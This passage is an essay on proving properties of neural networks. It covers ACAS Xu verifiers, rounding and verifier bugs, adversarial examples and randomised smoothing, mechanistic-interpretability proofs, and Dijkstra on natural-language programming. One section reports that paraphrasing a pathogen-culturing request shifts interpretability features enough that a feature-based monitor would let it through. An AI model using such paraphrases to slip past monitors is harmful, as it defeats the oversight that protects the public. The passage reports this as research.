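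Current language models are many times larger than GPT-2. Faster verifiers may narrow that gap, but verification would still require an exact property to check. "The next token stays the same" is exact, but we would learn little from proving it about whether an answer is true or harmless. Nobody has a formula for truth or harmlessness like the ones for ACAS Xu.

### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

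Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but computers round numbers. In common 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, because it cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. A network's scores can therefore differ slightly from the ones in the proof, which may change its advice when two scores are almost equal. The verifier Reluplex also used rounded arithmetic, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the results without guaranteeing them.

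The competition's referees also faced this problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that missed the requirement by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to satisfy the conditions exactly, and the referees run the network themselves with a fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues concede that a different version might still give a different verdict on the closest cases.

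For many properties, proving slightly more than necessary answers this objection. Suppose a verifier shows that the score for "clear" is always at least 1 above the lowest score, and an engineer shows that rounding can never move a score by more than 0.001. Rounding then cannot make "clear" the lowest score. Some tools also include rounding in their bounds, as the verifier PyRAT does when it runs on an ordinary processor. Dijkstra's advice to list the machine properties that a proof relies on applies here unchanged. The difficulty remains for properties that hold only by a very small margin.

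Ordinary bugs in verifiers may matter more. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One did so 955 times, largely because of a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The winner made one mistake, and the runner-up, Vibecheck, made none. Two researchers had built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

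A false claim of proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. On the small image transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Nobody refuted any of them, but the designers had removed most questions with known counterexamples, so the set is a weak test for false proofs. Verifiers could address this by writing out their proofs for a separate checker. Several research groups are working on this, and Ladner and colleagues name it as a long-term goal for the competition.

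### Safe advice and safe flight

A proof about a single piece of advice does not establish that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The aircraft turns, the positions change, and the system gives new advice, which depends partly on the old. Networks that alternated between "strong left" and "strong right" every second would never violate property 3, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to determine whether following the advice prevents collisions.

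Verifiers can handle some complete control loops if someone supplies a model of how the vehicle moves. One set of questions in VNN-COMP combines a controller, a model of motion and a safety condition into a single network, and the tools must determine whether the system can ever leave the safe states. Three tools settled all 12 questions, proving six and refuting six. These systems have at most six variables. In another set, about keeping a small drone stable, the model of the drone's motion is a trained network that approximates the physics. The proof applies to a real drone only as far as that approximation does. Barwise made the same point about models of computers, which are more accurate than this one.

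The remaining objection is that the ten properties cover only a small part of the task. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the full range of inputs. That fraction is a crude measure, since these inputs are among the most dangerous situations, but the property requires very little in them. Two aircraft that approach head-on at these speeds from 1,800 feet meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so useful advice has to come much earlier.

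Engineers can add more properties, and the original table seems to be an unusually complete source of them for ACAS Xu. They could require the network to give the same advice as the table at every point, but that would rule out some improvements. Katz and colleagues note that the networks sometimes do better than the table because they respond smoothly to situations that fall between its entries. The requirement behind the table was to have few collisions and few needless alerts. Checking this still takes simulation and flight tests, because it concerns how often these events happen in real encounters.

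## An image classifier: a trained system whose task nobody can define

The designers of ACAS Xu had a table of scores for their networks to reproduce, but nobody has a table of the correct labels for all possible pictures, or a formula for "this picture shows a cat". In *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2017), David Parnas recalls how early AI researchers looked for rules for recognizing written characters. They asked people how they told an 8 from a B and programmed the answers, but people could not explain how they read the characters, and the rules consistently failed.

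Developers of image classifiers therefore use examples. They collect pictures that people have labelled and train a network until its labels mostly match the people's labels. They keep some of the labelled pictures out of training and report the share that the network labels correctly.

The labelled pictures are exact, but they do not specify the task. A program that stored all the training pictures with their labels and answered "cat" to everything else would match every training label. Developers could catch this program by testing it on pictures kept out of the training, but such a test only estimates an average. If future pictures come from the same source, the network will get about the same share of them right as it did in the test. The developers still do not know which pictures it will get wrong, or how well it will do on pictures from other sources.

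### Many networks that fit the same pictures

Many settings of a classifier's weights can fit the same pictures, just as two different formulas can both turn 2 into 6. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) measured how much such networks differ. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. They changed only the random seed between training runs, which is the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights.

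On ordinary test pictures, the copies averaged 75.9 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary pictures barely predicted its score on altered ones. Even copies with the same score labeled pictures differently. On average, two copies disagreed on 16 percent of the ordinary pictures and on 51 percent of the pictures in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects in varied settings and positions.

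D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on the test, and nothing in the procedure selects the ones that will do well elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where a bad rule improves accuracy on the training examples. One skin cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots, and every copy trained on such pictures will tend to make the same mistake. With underspecification, the seed helps determine which mistakes a copy makes, so we may learn little about one copy by testing another.

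More data helped only partly. A larger classifier, first trained on a huge separate collection, got 86.2 percent of ordinary pictures right. Its copies differed from one another less than those of ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures, but more on pictures with altered contrast. D'Amour and colleagues recommended that developers state the behaviour they require and test for it separately. One requirement that people can state exactly is that a tiny change to a picture should not change its label.

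### How tiny changes add up

Ordinary classifiers fail this requirement badly. An attacker can usually make the network change its label for a correctly classified picture by altering the picture too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

A linear classifier shows how this is possible. Suppose it computes a score from the inputs x₁ to xₙ,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

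and answers "cat" if the score is positive. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. Together these changes lower the score by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, gives the classifier 150,528 inputs. Suppose each input lies between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and the picture's score is 5. Computers usually store 256 levels of each colour, so the smallest possible change to an input is 1/255. Changing every input by that amount can lower the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9, which is enough to turn "cat" into "not cat".

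If the steps were up or down at random instead, most of their effects would cancel out, and the score would typically change by only 0.015. A tester who added random noise with steps of the same size would almost never find the failure, but an attacker who knows the signs of the weights would find it immediately.

Deep networks are not linear, but a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay on, so the same calculation works for small enough changes. For larger changes, attackers calculate how the score changes with each pixel, adjust the picture slightly and repeat. The network was trained by the same method, applied to its weights instead of the picture.

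The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a failed attack on such a network shows only that this particular attack found no adversarial example. Dijkstra made the same point about testing programs. Stronger attacks later broke many of the proposed defences. This limit of testing led some researchers to look for proofs.

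### Robustness as a partial specification

A proof needs an exact requirement. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use the standard one. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at a picture x if

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for the size of the change, which researchers usually measure in one of two ways. The maximum norm is the largest change in any single input. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A Euclidean change of 1 could take one colour value from 0 to 255, or alter 1,000 colour values by 8 each.

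Local robustness is a partial specification. It covers a vast number of pictures exactly, but leaves open which label is right. No classifier with more than one label can satisfy it at every picture. We could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog in steps smaller than ε, and if no step were allowed to change the label, the classifier would have to label the dog "cat" too.

Somebody therefore has to choose which pictures the requirement covers. It should cover realistic pictures, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that realistic inputs usually have no precise definition. The most common solution is to use small regions around the training examples, so even the formal requirement depends on the examples.

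### Proving robustness by adding noise

Verifiers that split a network into cases can check local robustness, but they work poorly on large networks. Cohen and colleagues instead changed the classifier by randomised smoothing. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of a picture and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy. It then runs the original network on all the copies and returns the most common label.

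Suppose the network labels a noisy copy "cat" with a probability of at least p_A, and gives any other label with a probability of at most p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then returns "cat" for every picture within the Euclidean distance

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because a normally distributed quantity is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its average 99 percent of the time. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

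The proof relies on overlap. If someone changes the picture by a distance d, its noisy copies still largely coincide with the noisy copies of the original, so the share labelled "cat" can only fall so far. Cohen and colleagues showed that the worst possible network is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the change. For that network, the probability of "cat" falls from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

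where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, it falls from 0.99 to 0.91 at a distance of 0.5 and to 0.63 at a distance of 1. It reaches one half at 1.16, and up to that point "cat" is still the most common label.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from samples, using the same reasoning as the rule of three. If the network labels all n noisy copies "cat", we can be 99.9 percent confident that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). With 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. That is the largest radius 100,000 copies can give at this confidence, even for a network that labels every picture "cat". Certifying one ImageNet picture this way took 110 seconds in 2019.

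The theorem holds for any network, so the network can remain a black box. This is consistent with Dijkstra's argument about black boxes, because the proof is about the averaging around the network, and people designed that averaging so that they could reason about it.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly and that have a robustness certificate at a given radius. Apart from a small risk of sampling error, no attack within that radius can push accuracy below this figure. Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might lower it.

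Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) improve on the original smoothing method in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They use a second network to remove most of the noise from each copy before classifying it, and train the classifier on the cases where this works worst. Hu and colleagues avoid sampling by building networks of up to two billion weights in which no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs. If such a network's score is 0.3 above the point where the label changes, no change to the picture smaller than 0.3 can alter the label.

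*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports a result for ordinary smoothing on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones by their accuracy under a standard set of four attacks. The table gives results from all four papers, including those for the most robust classifiers in *VanillaBench*. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

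| Pictures | Permitted change | Evidence | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Accuracy certified or under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean | Attack | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean | Certificate (smoothing with noise removal) | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42, Euclidean | Certificate (limited layers) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 in each input | Attack | 93.6% | 75.3% |
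| ImageNet | 0.14, Euclidean | Certificate (smoothing) | – | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.14, Euclidean | Certificate (limited layers) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1, Euclidean | Certificate (limited layers) | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 in each input | Attack | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The certificates and the attacks concern different classifiers, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between them is real weakness and how much is robustness that nobody has proved. Making a classifier more robust also lowers its accuracy. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5 percent of CIFAR-10 and 91 percent of ImageNet right. The most robust ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison is 12 points below the best ordinary one on unchanged pictures, and the classifier Hu and colleagues trained for a radius of 1 is 50 points below.

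### Certificates for wrong answers

The definition of local robustness compares the label of a changed picture with the label of the original, not with the correct label. If a classifier labels a cat as a dog, a certificate may guarantee that it will also label every similar picture as a dog. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.1 percent of the pictures, but its certified accuracy was 56.1 percent. The difference appears to consist of pictures with a stable but wrong label, which would be one in five of those certified.

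An attacker could exploit this. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of the region around the adversarial picture in which the classifier provably returns the same wrong label. Someone who received such a picture with its certificate would have no reason to doubt the label.

A certificate also covers only changes that are small in the chosen norm. Moving a detailed picture sideways by one pixel changes many of the classifier's inputs a lot, although people hardly notice. Pixelation, on which the copies of ResNet-50 differed, is also usually far outside a radius of 0.14.

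Zargarbashi and colleagues weaken the guarantee further to save time. Their smoothing certificates need 2,000 runs of the network per picture, so they replace the certificate with a check that needs one run. They calibrate the check on sample pictures so that, on average, it wrongly approves at most 5 percent of future pictures after an attacker has changed their label. Like the guarantees for safety benchmarks, this one limits a failure rate, and it holds only if the future pictures, before any attack, resemble the sample.

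### Small changes and small effects

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra argued that familiar devices mislead us about programs. A violinist who slightly misplaces a finger plays only slightly out of tune. But he wrote that computing has "no meaningful metric in which 'small' changes and 'small' effects go hand in hand", and that it never will.

The weights of a trained network are a counterexample. Gradient descent works only because a small change to a weight usually has a small and predictable effect on the loss. Networks also tolerate rounding. Hu and colleagues trained theirs with a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and still got better results than earlier networks of this kind. Engineers can often delete many of a network's smallest weights with little loss of accuracy, whereas deleting a compiler's shortest instructions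 would almost certainly break it. The tolerance has limits, though. When Hu and colleagues trained an older design in the same format, its numbers occasionally grew too large to store.

Dijkstra was thinking of changes to single bits, and he was right about those even for networks. In the common 32-bit format, changing the last bit of the number 0.5 alters it by about 0.00000006, while changing the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. It is therefore more useful to measure a change to a network by how much its numbers change than by how many bits change.

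Adversarial examples support Dijkstra's claim in part. In the linear classifier, the change in the score is proportional to ε, so halving ε halves it. But that change is the sum of 150,528 tiny contributions, and the label changes abruptly when the score crosses zero. A change that looks small to a person can therefore have a large effect on the classifier's output.

Developers can limit this effect by design. Hu and colleagues' networks have scores that can never change by more than the picture does, which gives these programs the kind of metric that Dijkstra said computing would never have. One test then covers every picture in a region, an inference that Dijkstra allowed for hammers but not for programs. So far, giving networks this property has made them much less accurate.

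### Programs that rest on rules of thumb

Parnas shares Dijkstra's distrust of heuristics and counts machine learning among them. He argues that people can use rules of thumb safely because most people will ignore a rule when following it would be stupid, whereas a computer will follow it anyway. He allows a program to use a heuristic only to choose among solutions that meet the specification, or to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish that none exists. Reluplex, the verifier used on ACAS Xu, uses a heuristic in the second way, because its rule for when to split mainly affects how long the search takes. An image classifier fits neither exception, because the label it returns may be wrong.

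Other researchers have tried to specify part of the task instead of giving up on trained programs. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends research on partial specifications that state necessary conditions for correctness, such as local robustness. It notes that engineers already write partial specifications for conventional software, because full ones take so much work.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes a way to write conditions about things that nobody can define, such as stop signs. Developers train a second network to recognise them and use it in the specification. They could then require the network that drives the car to slow down whenever the second network reports a stop sign. This requirement is exact because both networks are formulas. But a proof would show only that the driving network slows down when the second network reports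 a sign, and that report may be wrong. The paper suggests that regulators or testing bodies could supply such networks as common references, which would at least let outsiders examine them.

None of this would satisfy Parnas, who wants programs that people can show to be correct in any situation. When a task does not allow this, he recommends changing the task. He describes a laboratory that tried to build a robot to find tools in a heap on an assembly line. The robot's vision was not good enough, so the workers began handing it each tool, which it stored and recorded the location of. This works when people control the surroundings, but a doctor cannot arrange a patient's skin to make a tumour easy to identify.

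Parnas also wrote that conventional algorithms generally do better than neural networks, which has turned out to be wrong for recognising pictures. His warning about reliance has held up better. He considers programs that almost always work dangerous, because people come to depend on them and may not notice a failure. He thinks AI methods carry the least risk where a wrong answer is acceptable, as when a classifier sorts holiday photographs. An unnoticed failure on a medical picture could harm a patient. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease, and the copies differed more in accuracy on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on pictures from familiar types. A clinic with the missing type of camera would have to test the particular copy it meant to use.

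## A small transformer that finds the largest number: proof from a model's internal structure

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about an image classifier without using its internal structure, and a verifier such as Reluplex uses that structure only to split the network into cases. Dijkstra proposed using a mechanism's structure, rather than treating it as a black box, to show that if a few cases work, the others must work too. He was thinking of structures that people had designed. Nobody designs the weights of a trained network, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability study them to work out what calculation the network performs. If they succeed, a proof might start from their account.

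In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on a task with a one-line specification. Given four whole numbers from 0 to 63, the model must return the largest.

### How the model finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed. Each model has about 8,300 weights and was trained on fewer than 2.5 percent of the 16,777,216 possible lists. On average, the models answer 99.92 percent of all lists correctly. By Dijkstra's standard such a program is wrong, since it fails on about 13,000 lists. A beginner could write a correct one in a few lines. Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether they could prove how often a model is right with less work than running it on every list.

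The model turns each of the four numbers into 32 values, then takes a weighted average of the four sets. An operation called attention sets each number's share of the average. Gross and colleagues found from the model's weights that a number's share depends almost entirely on its size, and is about 3.4 times the share of a number smaller by one. In the list 12, 11, 10, 3, the shares are about 73, 21, 6 and 0 percent. Even alongside three 11s, a 12 has a share of 53 percent.

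The rest of the model mostly copies numbers from the average to the output. Each number in the average raises its own score more than any other number's, so the number with the largest share usually gets the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only one list in 7,000 consists entirely of those. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

### From every list to three numbers at a time

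The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. This takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, it would take 2^148 operations, about 2^70 times as many as it took to train the large language model GPT-3.

The first part of each shorter proof is a theorem that a certain calculation never returns more than the model's true accuracy, whatever its weights are. The second part is the result of running that calculation on a particular model, which gives a proven lower bound on that model's accuracy. If the researchers have misunderstood how the model works, the bound will be low but still true, whereas the Pentium engineers' mistaken reasoning about their table led them to a false conclusion.

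The first shortcut reduces every list to lists with at most three different numbers. Take the list 50, 20, 30, 40. A wrong answer wins only if its score is higher than the score of 50. If we leave the order of the numbers aside, the wrong answer's lead has the same sign as

A + f(20) + f(30),

where A stands for the contributions of the largest number and the last one, which has a special role because the model gives its answer at the last position. Suppose the model is right about 50, 20, 20, 40 and about 50, 30, 30, 40. Then A + 2f(20) and A + 2f(30) are both negative. Their average is A + f(20) + f(30), so that is negative too, and the model is right about the original list.

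There are at most 64³, or 262,144, ways to choose the three numbers, however long the list is. The actual proof also assumes the worst order for each choice. It relies mainly on attention forming an average, which people designed into the architecture.

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues had to use the structure that training had produced. Small numbers get tiny shares, so a proof can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group. They built 100 proof strategies of this kind, for a total of 102 with the two longer ones. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

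| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% (exact) |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Smaller numbers treated as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with every worst case taken separately | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ in how they add up worst cases. Suppose two parts of the model both depend on the last number. As that number changes, one part contributes anything from −10 to 10 and the other contributes the opposite, so their sum is always 0. Adding the two worst cases gives −20, because each assumes a different last number. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

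A bound of 95.3 percent means that the model provably answers at least that share of all possible lists correctly, including lists that nobody has run. The proof doesn't show whether the model answers the remaining lists correctly. This bound comes from counting lists, whereas the rule of three gives a statistical bound that depends on a random sample. The three-number strategy also works for longer lists, and for models that find the largest of 20 numbers, it gave an average proven accuracy of 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

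These proofs would not yet pass a proof checker. Gross and colleagues give only sketches of some theorems behind the shorter proofs, and they leave the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic to future work.

### Why small residues spoil short proofs

The model computes the shares from attention scores, which form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might be compared with. The table is the product of four matrices of weights. One simple pattern, in which scores rise with the size of the number, is on average about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

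A short proof can calculate the strong patterns exactly, but it also needs a limit on how much the remainder can affect the scores. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainder looks like noise. They multiplied out the four leftover matrices and found that the remainder changes the difference between two numbers' scores by less than 1.85. The main pattern raises the score by about 7 from each number to the next, so the remainder is too small to reverse the order of the scores.

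A shorter proof has to avoid multiplying out the matrices. Measuring how much each leftover matrix can stretch its input takes less computation. The four stretch factors are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and multiplying them leads to a limit of 43 instead of 1.85. A remainder that large could outweigh the difference between the scores of numbers six apart. A measure of each matrix's size that takes even less computation gives a limit of 2,732, about six times the difference between the scores of 0 and 63, so a proof based on it would establish nothing.

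The real effect would be as large as 43 only if each matrix turned its input to exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. The leftover matrices don't line up this way, but a proof has to explain why, and nobody has found a short explanation.

A better method brought the limit down to 5.67, less than one step between neighbouring numbers, and proofs of this type reach an average of 67.5 percent. The shortest version, which never multiplies the matrices together, gives a limit of 97, and the average falls to 31.6 percent. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest that researchers might have to replace worst-case proofs with arguments about what typically happens. Those arguments could give much better estimates, but without the certainty that Dijkstra wanted from a proof.

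### Larger models and other tasks

A one-layer model without ordinary hidden units is an easy case. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the method to a layer of ReLU units that adds numbers and keeps only the remainder, as a clock does with hours. People still had to write a new proof for each kind of model and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder is a second network that translates the values inside a model into a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof follows the features through the model and keeps a limit ε on the error of the translation. At each layer l, the limit becomes

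ε_l = K_l × ε_(l−1) + τ_l,

where K_l is the most by which the layer can enlarge a difference, and τ_l is the new error at that layer. If K is 2 everywhere, an error of 0.01 can grow to about 10 after ten layers. For a model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories, the limits were useful within a single layer but too large to prove anything about the whole model. The image classifiers of Hu and colleagues avoid this growth because their layers cannot enlarge differences at all.

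*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows that it is risky to read such features as descriptions of the model itself, as researchers often do. In one example, the strongest features for a request concerned culturing a pathogen. After a slight paraphrase they concerned workplace culture, so a monitor that relied on the features would have let the request through. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could leave only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in place. Some of this was a real change in the model, because GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21 percent of the replacements.

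Ladner and Althoff then used verifiers to prove, layer by layer, a limit on how far the translation could be from the model's own values. When they took these limits into account in training the translating network, the proved error fell by about 90 percent. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proved to survive every allowed change of wording.

Other researchers verify circuits, the small parts of a network that they think are responsible for a behaviour. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use a verifier to check whether a circuit and the full network, given the same input, can ever produce outputs that differ by more than a set amount. On image networks, circuits found by earlier methods that relied on sampling stopped matching the full network after tiny changes to the input. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that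 this method and the one by Gross and colleagues are still limited to small models because the proofs are hard to scale.

### Networks built to be understood

Dijkstra would have expected this trouble. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (EWD288), he warned that programmers who leave the proof until the program is complete can expect severe trouble. He proposed writing "intellectually manageable" programs instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones.

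One of Dijkstra's rules was to give each compound instruction a description that hides its cases. "If x is negative, change its sign" becomes "replace x by its absolute value", which covers both cases. He told programmers who could not find such a description to take that as a warning that they were about to make a mess. "Give larger numbers a larger share" describes the small transformer in this way, but it is only approximately true, and the model's deviations from it spoil the short proofs.

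Some researchers now follow Dijkstra's advice by changing how they train models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most weights, up to 999 in every 1,000, to be zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. They then looked for the parts, or circuits, that perform 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well. The circuit that closes quoted text with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark, another records whether it is single or double, and attention carries this record to the end of the quoted text.

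Another circuit decides whether to close one or two square brackets. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average. Two open brackets among ten text fragments give an average of 0.2, but among 100 the average is only 0.02. The model did fail on long lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers had used the circuit's structure to choose a test that mattered, as Dijkstra recommended, but they had not proved anything about the model.

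*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that people can explain many of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and they do not expect sparse models to ever match the leading ones.

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) describes a less strict design that takes less compute to train. It does not restrict the weights, but it forces the values entering certain layers through a small number of active features. Those layers can use only the information in the features, so researchers who study the features are studying part of the model's real calculation. At 1.3 billion weights, this model takes an estimated 8 to 14 times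 as much compute to train as an ordinary one. Its features did at least as well as those from a separate translating network in most tests of interpretability, but such tests are far from a proof.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) combined a built structure with a proof. Somani first looked for exact circuits in a finished model the size of GPT-2, but kept finding ones that were almost right, and concluded that "we must build the object we can verify". Somani then replaced parts of the attention mechanism with short, readable programs and froze all the other weights, because in an earlier experiment with a tiny model, further training had restored performance through connections that bypassed the programs.

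The resulting circuit for closing quotations has three connections between its parts. A solver proved in 67 seconds that it chooses the right mark for all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small changes to its final internal values never alter the choice. Running the prompts would have been enough to establish the first claim, but not the second, which covers infinitely many changes. The proof does not cover other prompts, and Somani reports one on which the circuit fails. For a nearly identical task with brackets, no circuit was exact until it included all 144 of the model's attention heads.

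Dijkstra also promised that developing a program and its proof together would take less effort than developing the program alone. So far, producing both a network and a proof about it has taken more effort than training the network alone. Dijkstra's programmers would have saved time on debugging, but developers can train a network to do well without understanding it, so they have no comparable work to save.

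### Prospects for larger models

The best argument for continuing is that parts of the work can be reused. Gross and colleagues used the same strategies on all 151 models and on 604 more with longer lists or more possible numbers, without interpreting each one separately. The estimated computation needed for an understandable network has also fallen, although the more efficient design explains less. Researchers may not need to understand a whole model, either. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model to imitate a large one only on a narrow, important behaviour, such as refusing requests or deceiving users.

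*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using even imperfect proofs to judge any account of how a network works, because a more accurate account gives a higher bound and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Among proofs that treated the attention table as a single pattern, the bound tended to be higher for models in which that pattern was more dominant.

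The main objection is that a short proof needs a short explanation, and there may not be one. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". In that case, better tools for reading weights would not help. For now, exact claims about small parts of a model seem much more achievable than a useful proof about a whole language model.

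All these proofs also need an exact specification. Even if researchers found the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests, they would still lack a definition of "harmful".

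## Coding agents instructed in English: the argument against natural language programming

Although nobody can define "harmful" exactly, people could define most of what they want from a payroll program. Instead, they usually describe it in English and leave a programmer to work out the rest. A coding agent, a language model that changes files, runs commands and acts on the results, can now do much of that work. Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (EWD667; Dijkstra, 1979) argues against instructing computers in ordinary language.

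### The argument of EWD667

Dijkstra wrote that people had complained since the first computers about how much care programming demanded. They blamed the machine for carrying out instructions literally, even when a moment's thought would have revealed an obvious mistake. High-level languages were a significant improvement because many slips now produced an error message instead of a wrong answer, but programming still required the same care. Some people wanted to instruct machines in their native language instead. They expected this to make the machine more complicated but to let it take over more of the work.

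Dijkstra objected that communicating across an interface is itself work, so changing the interface can give both sides more to do instead of just moving a fixed amount of work from one to the other. Someone who writes an instruction in English doesn't have to write it exactly, but then has to find out how the machine interpreted it and correct any mistake in words that the machine may misinterpret again. Haldar, in *Dijkstra would've (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, divides this extra work into four parts: stating what one wants, interpreting the statement, checking that the meaning was preserved, and resolving ambiguities.

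Dijkstra took his evidence from the history of mathematics. He wrote that Greek mathematics got stuck because it relied on words and pictures. Algebra in the Islamic world died when it went back to words after a timid attempt at symbols. Europe advanced once Vieta, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole had designed formal notations.

This is too simple as history. Al-Khwarizmi, whose ninth-century textbook gave algebra its name, solved quadratic equations entirely in words. One of his problems asks for a number whose square, added to ten times the number, makes 39. His recipe is to halve the ten, square the result, add it to 39, take the root and subtract the five, which gives 3. In symbols, we add 25 to both sides of x² + 10x = 39 to get x² + 10x + 25 = 64. The left side is (x + 5)², so x + 5 = 8 and x = 3. Al-Khwarizmi needed a separate recipe for each of several kinds of equation, whereas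 a pupil who knows a few rules for symbols can derive them all. Dijkstra is therefore right in his more modest claim that notation lets schoolchildren do what once took a genius.

He thought symbols achieve this partly by ruling out nonsense. In an old joke, no cat has eight tails, and a cat has one more tail than no cat, so a cat has nine tails. Both statements look fine in English. If t(c) stands for the number of tails of cat c, the first means that t(c) is never 8, but the second cannot be written, because "no cat" is not a cat and so cannot replace c. Dijkstra concluded that the "naturalness" of our native tongues amounts to the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". Symbols exclude only some nonsense, since a programmer can still write a plus where a minus belongs.

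He then imagined that people had only ever communicated with computers in ordinary language. Computer science would have consisted mainly of finding a way from ordinary language to a well-defined formal system, and he guessed that doing this well would have taken "a few thousand years". He ended by taking consolation in a gut feeling that machines instructed in ordinary language would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use".

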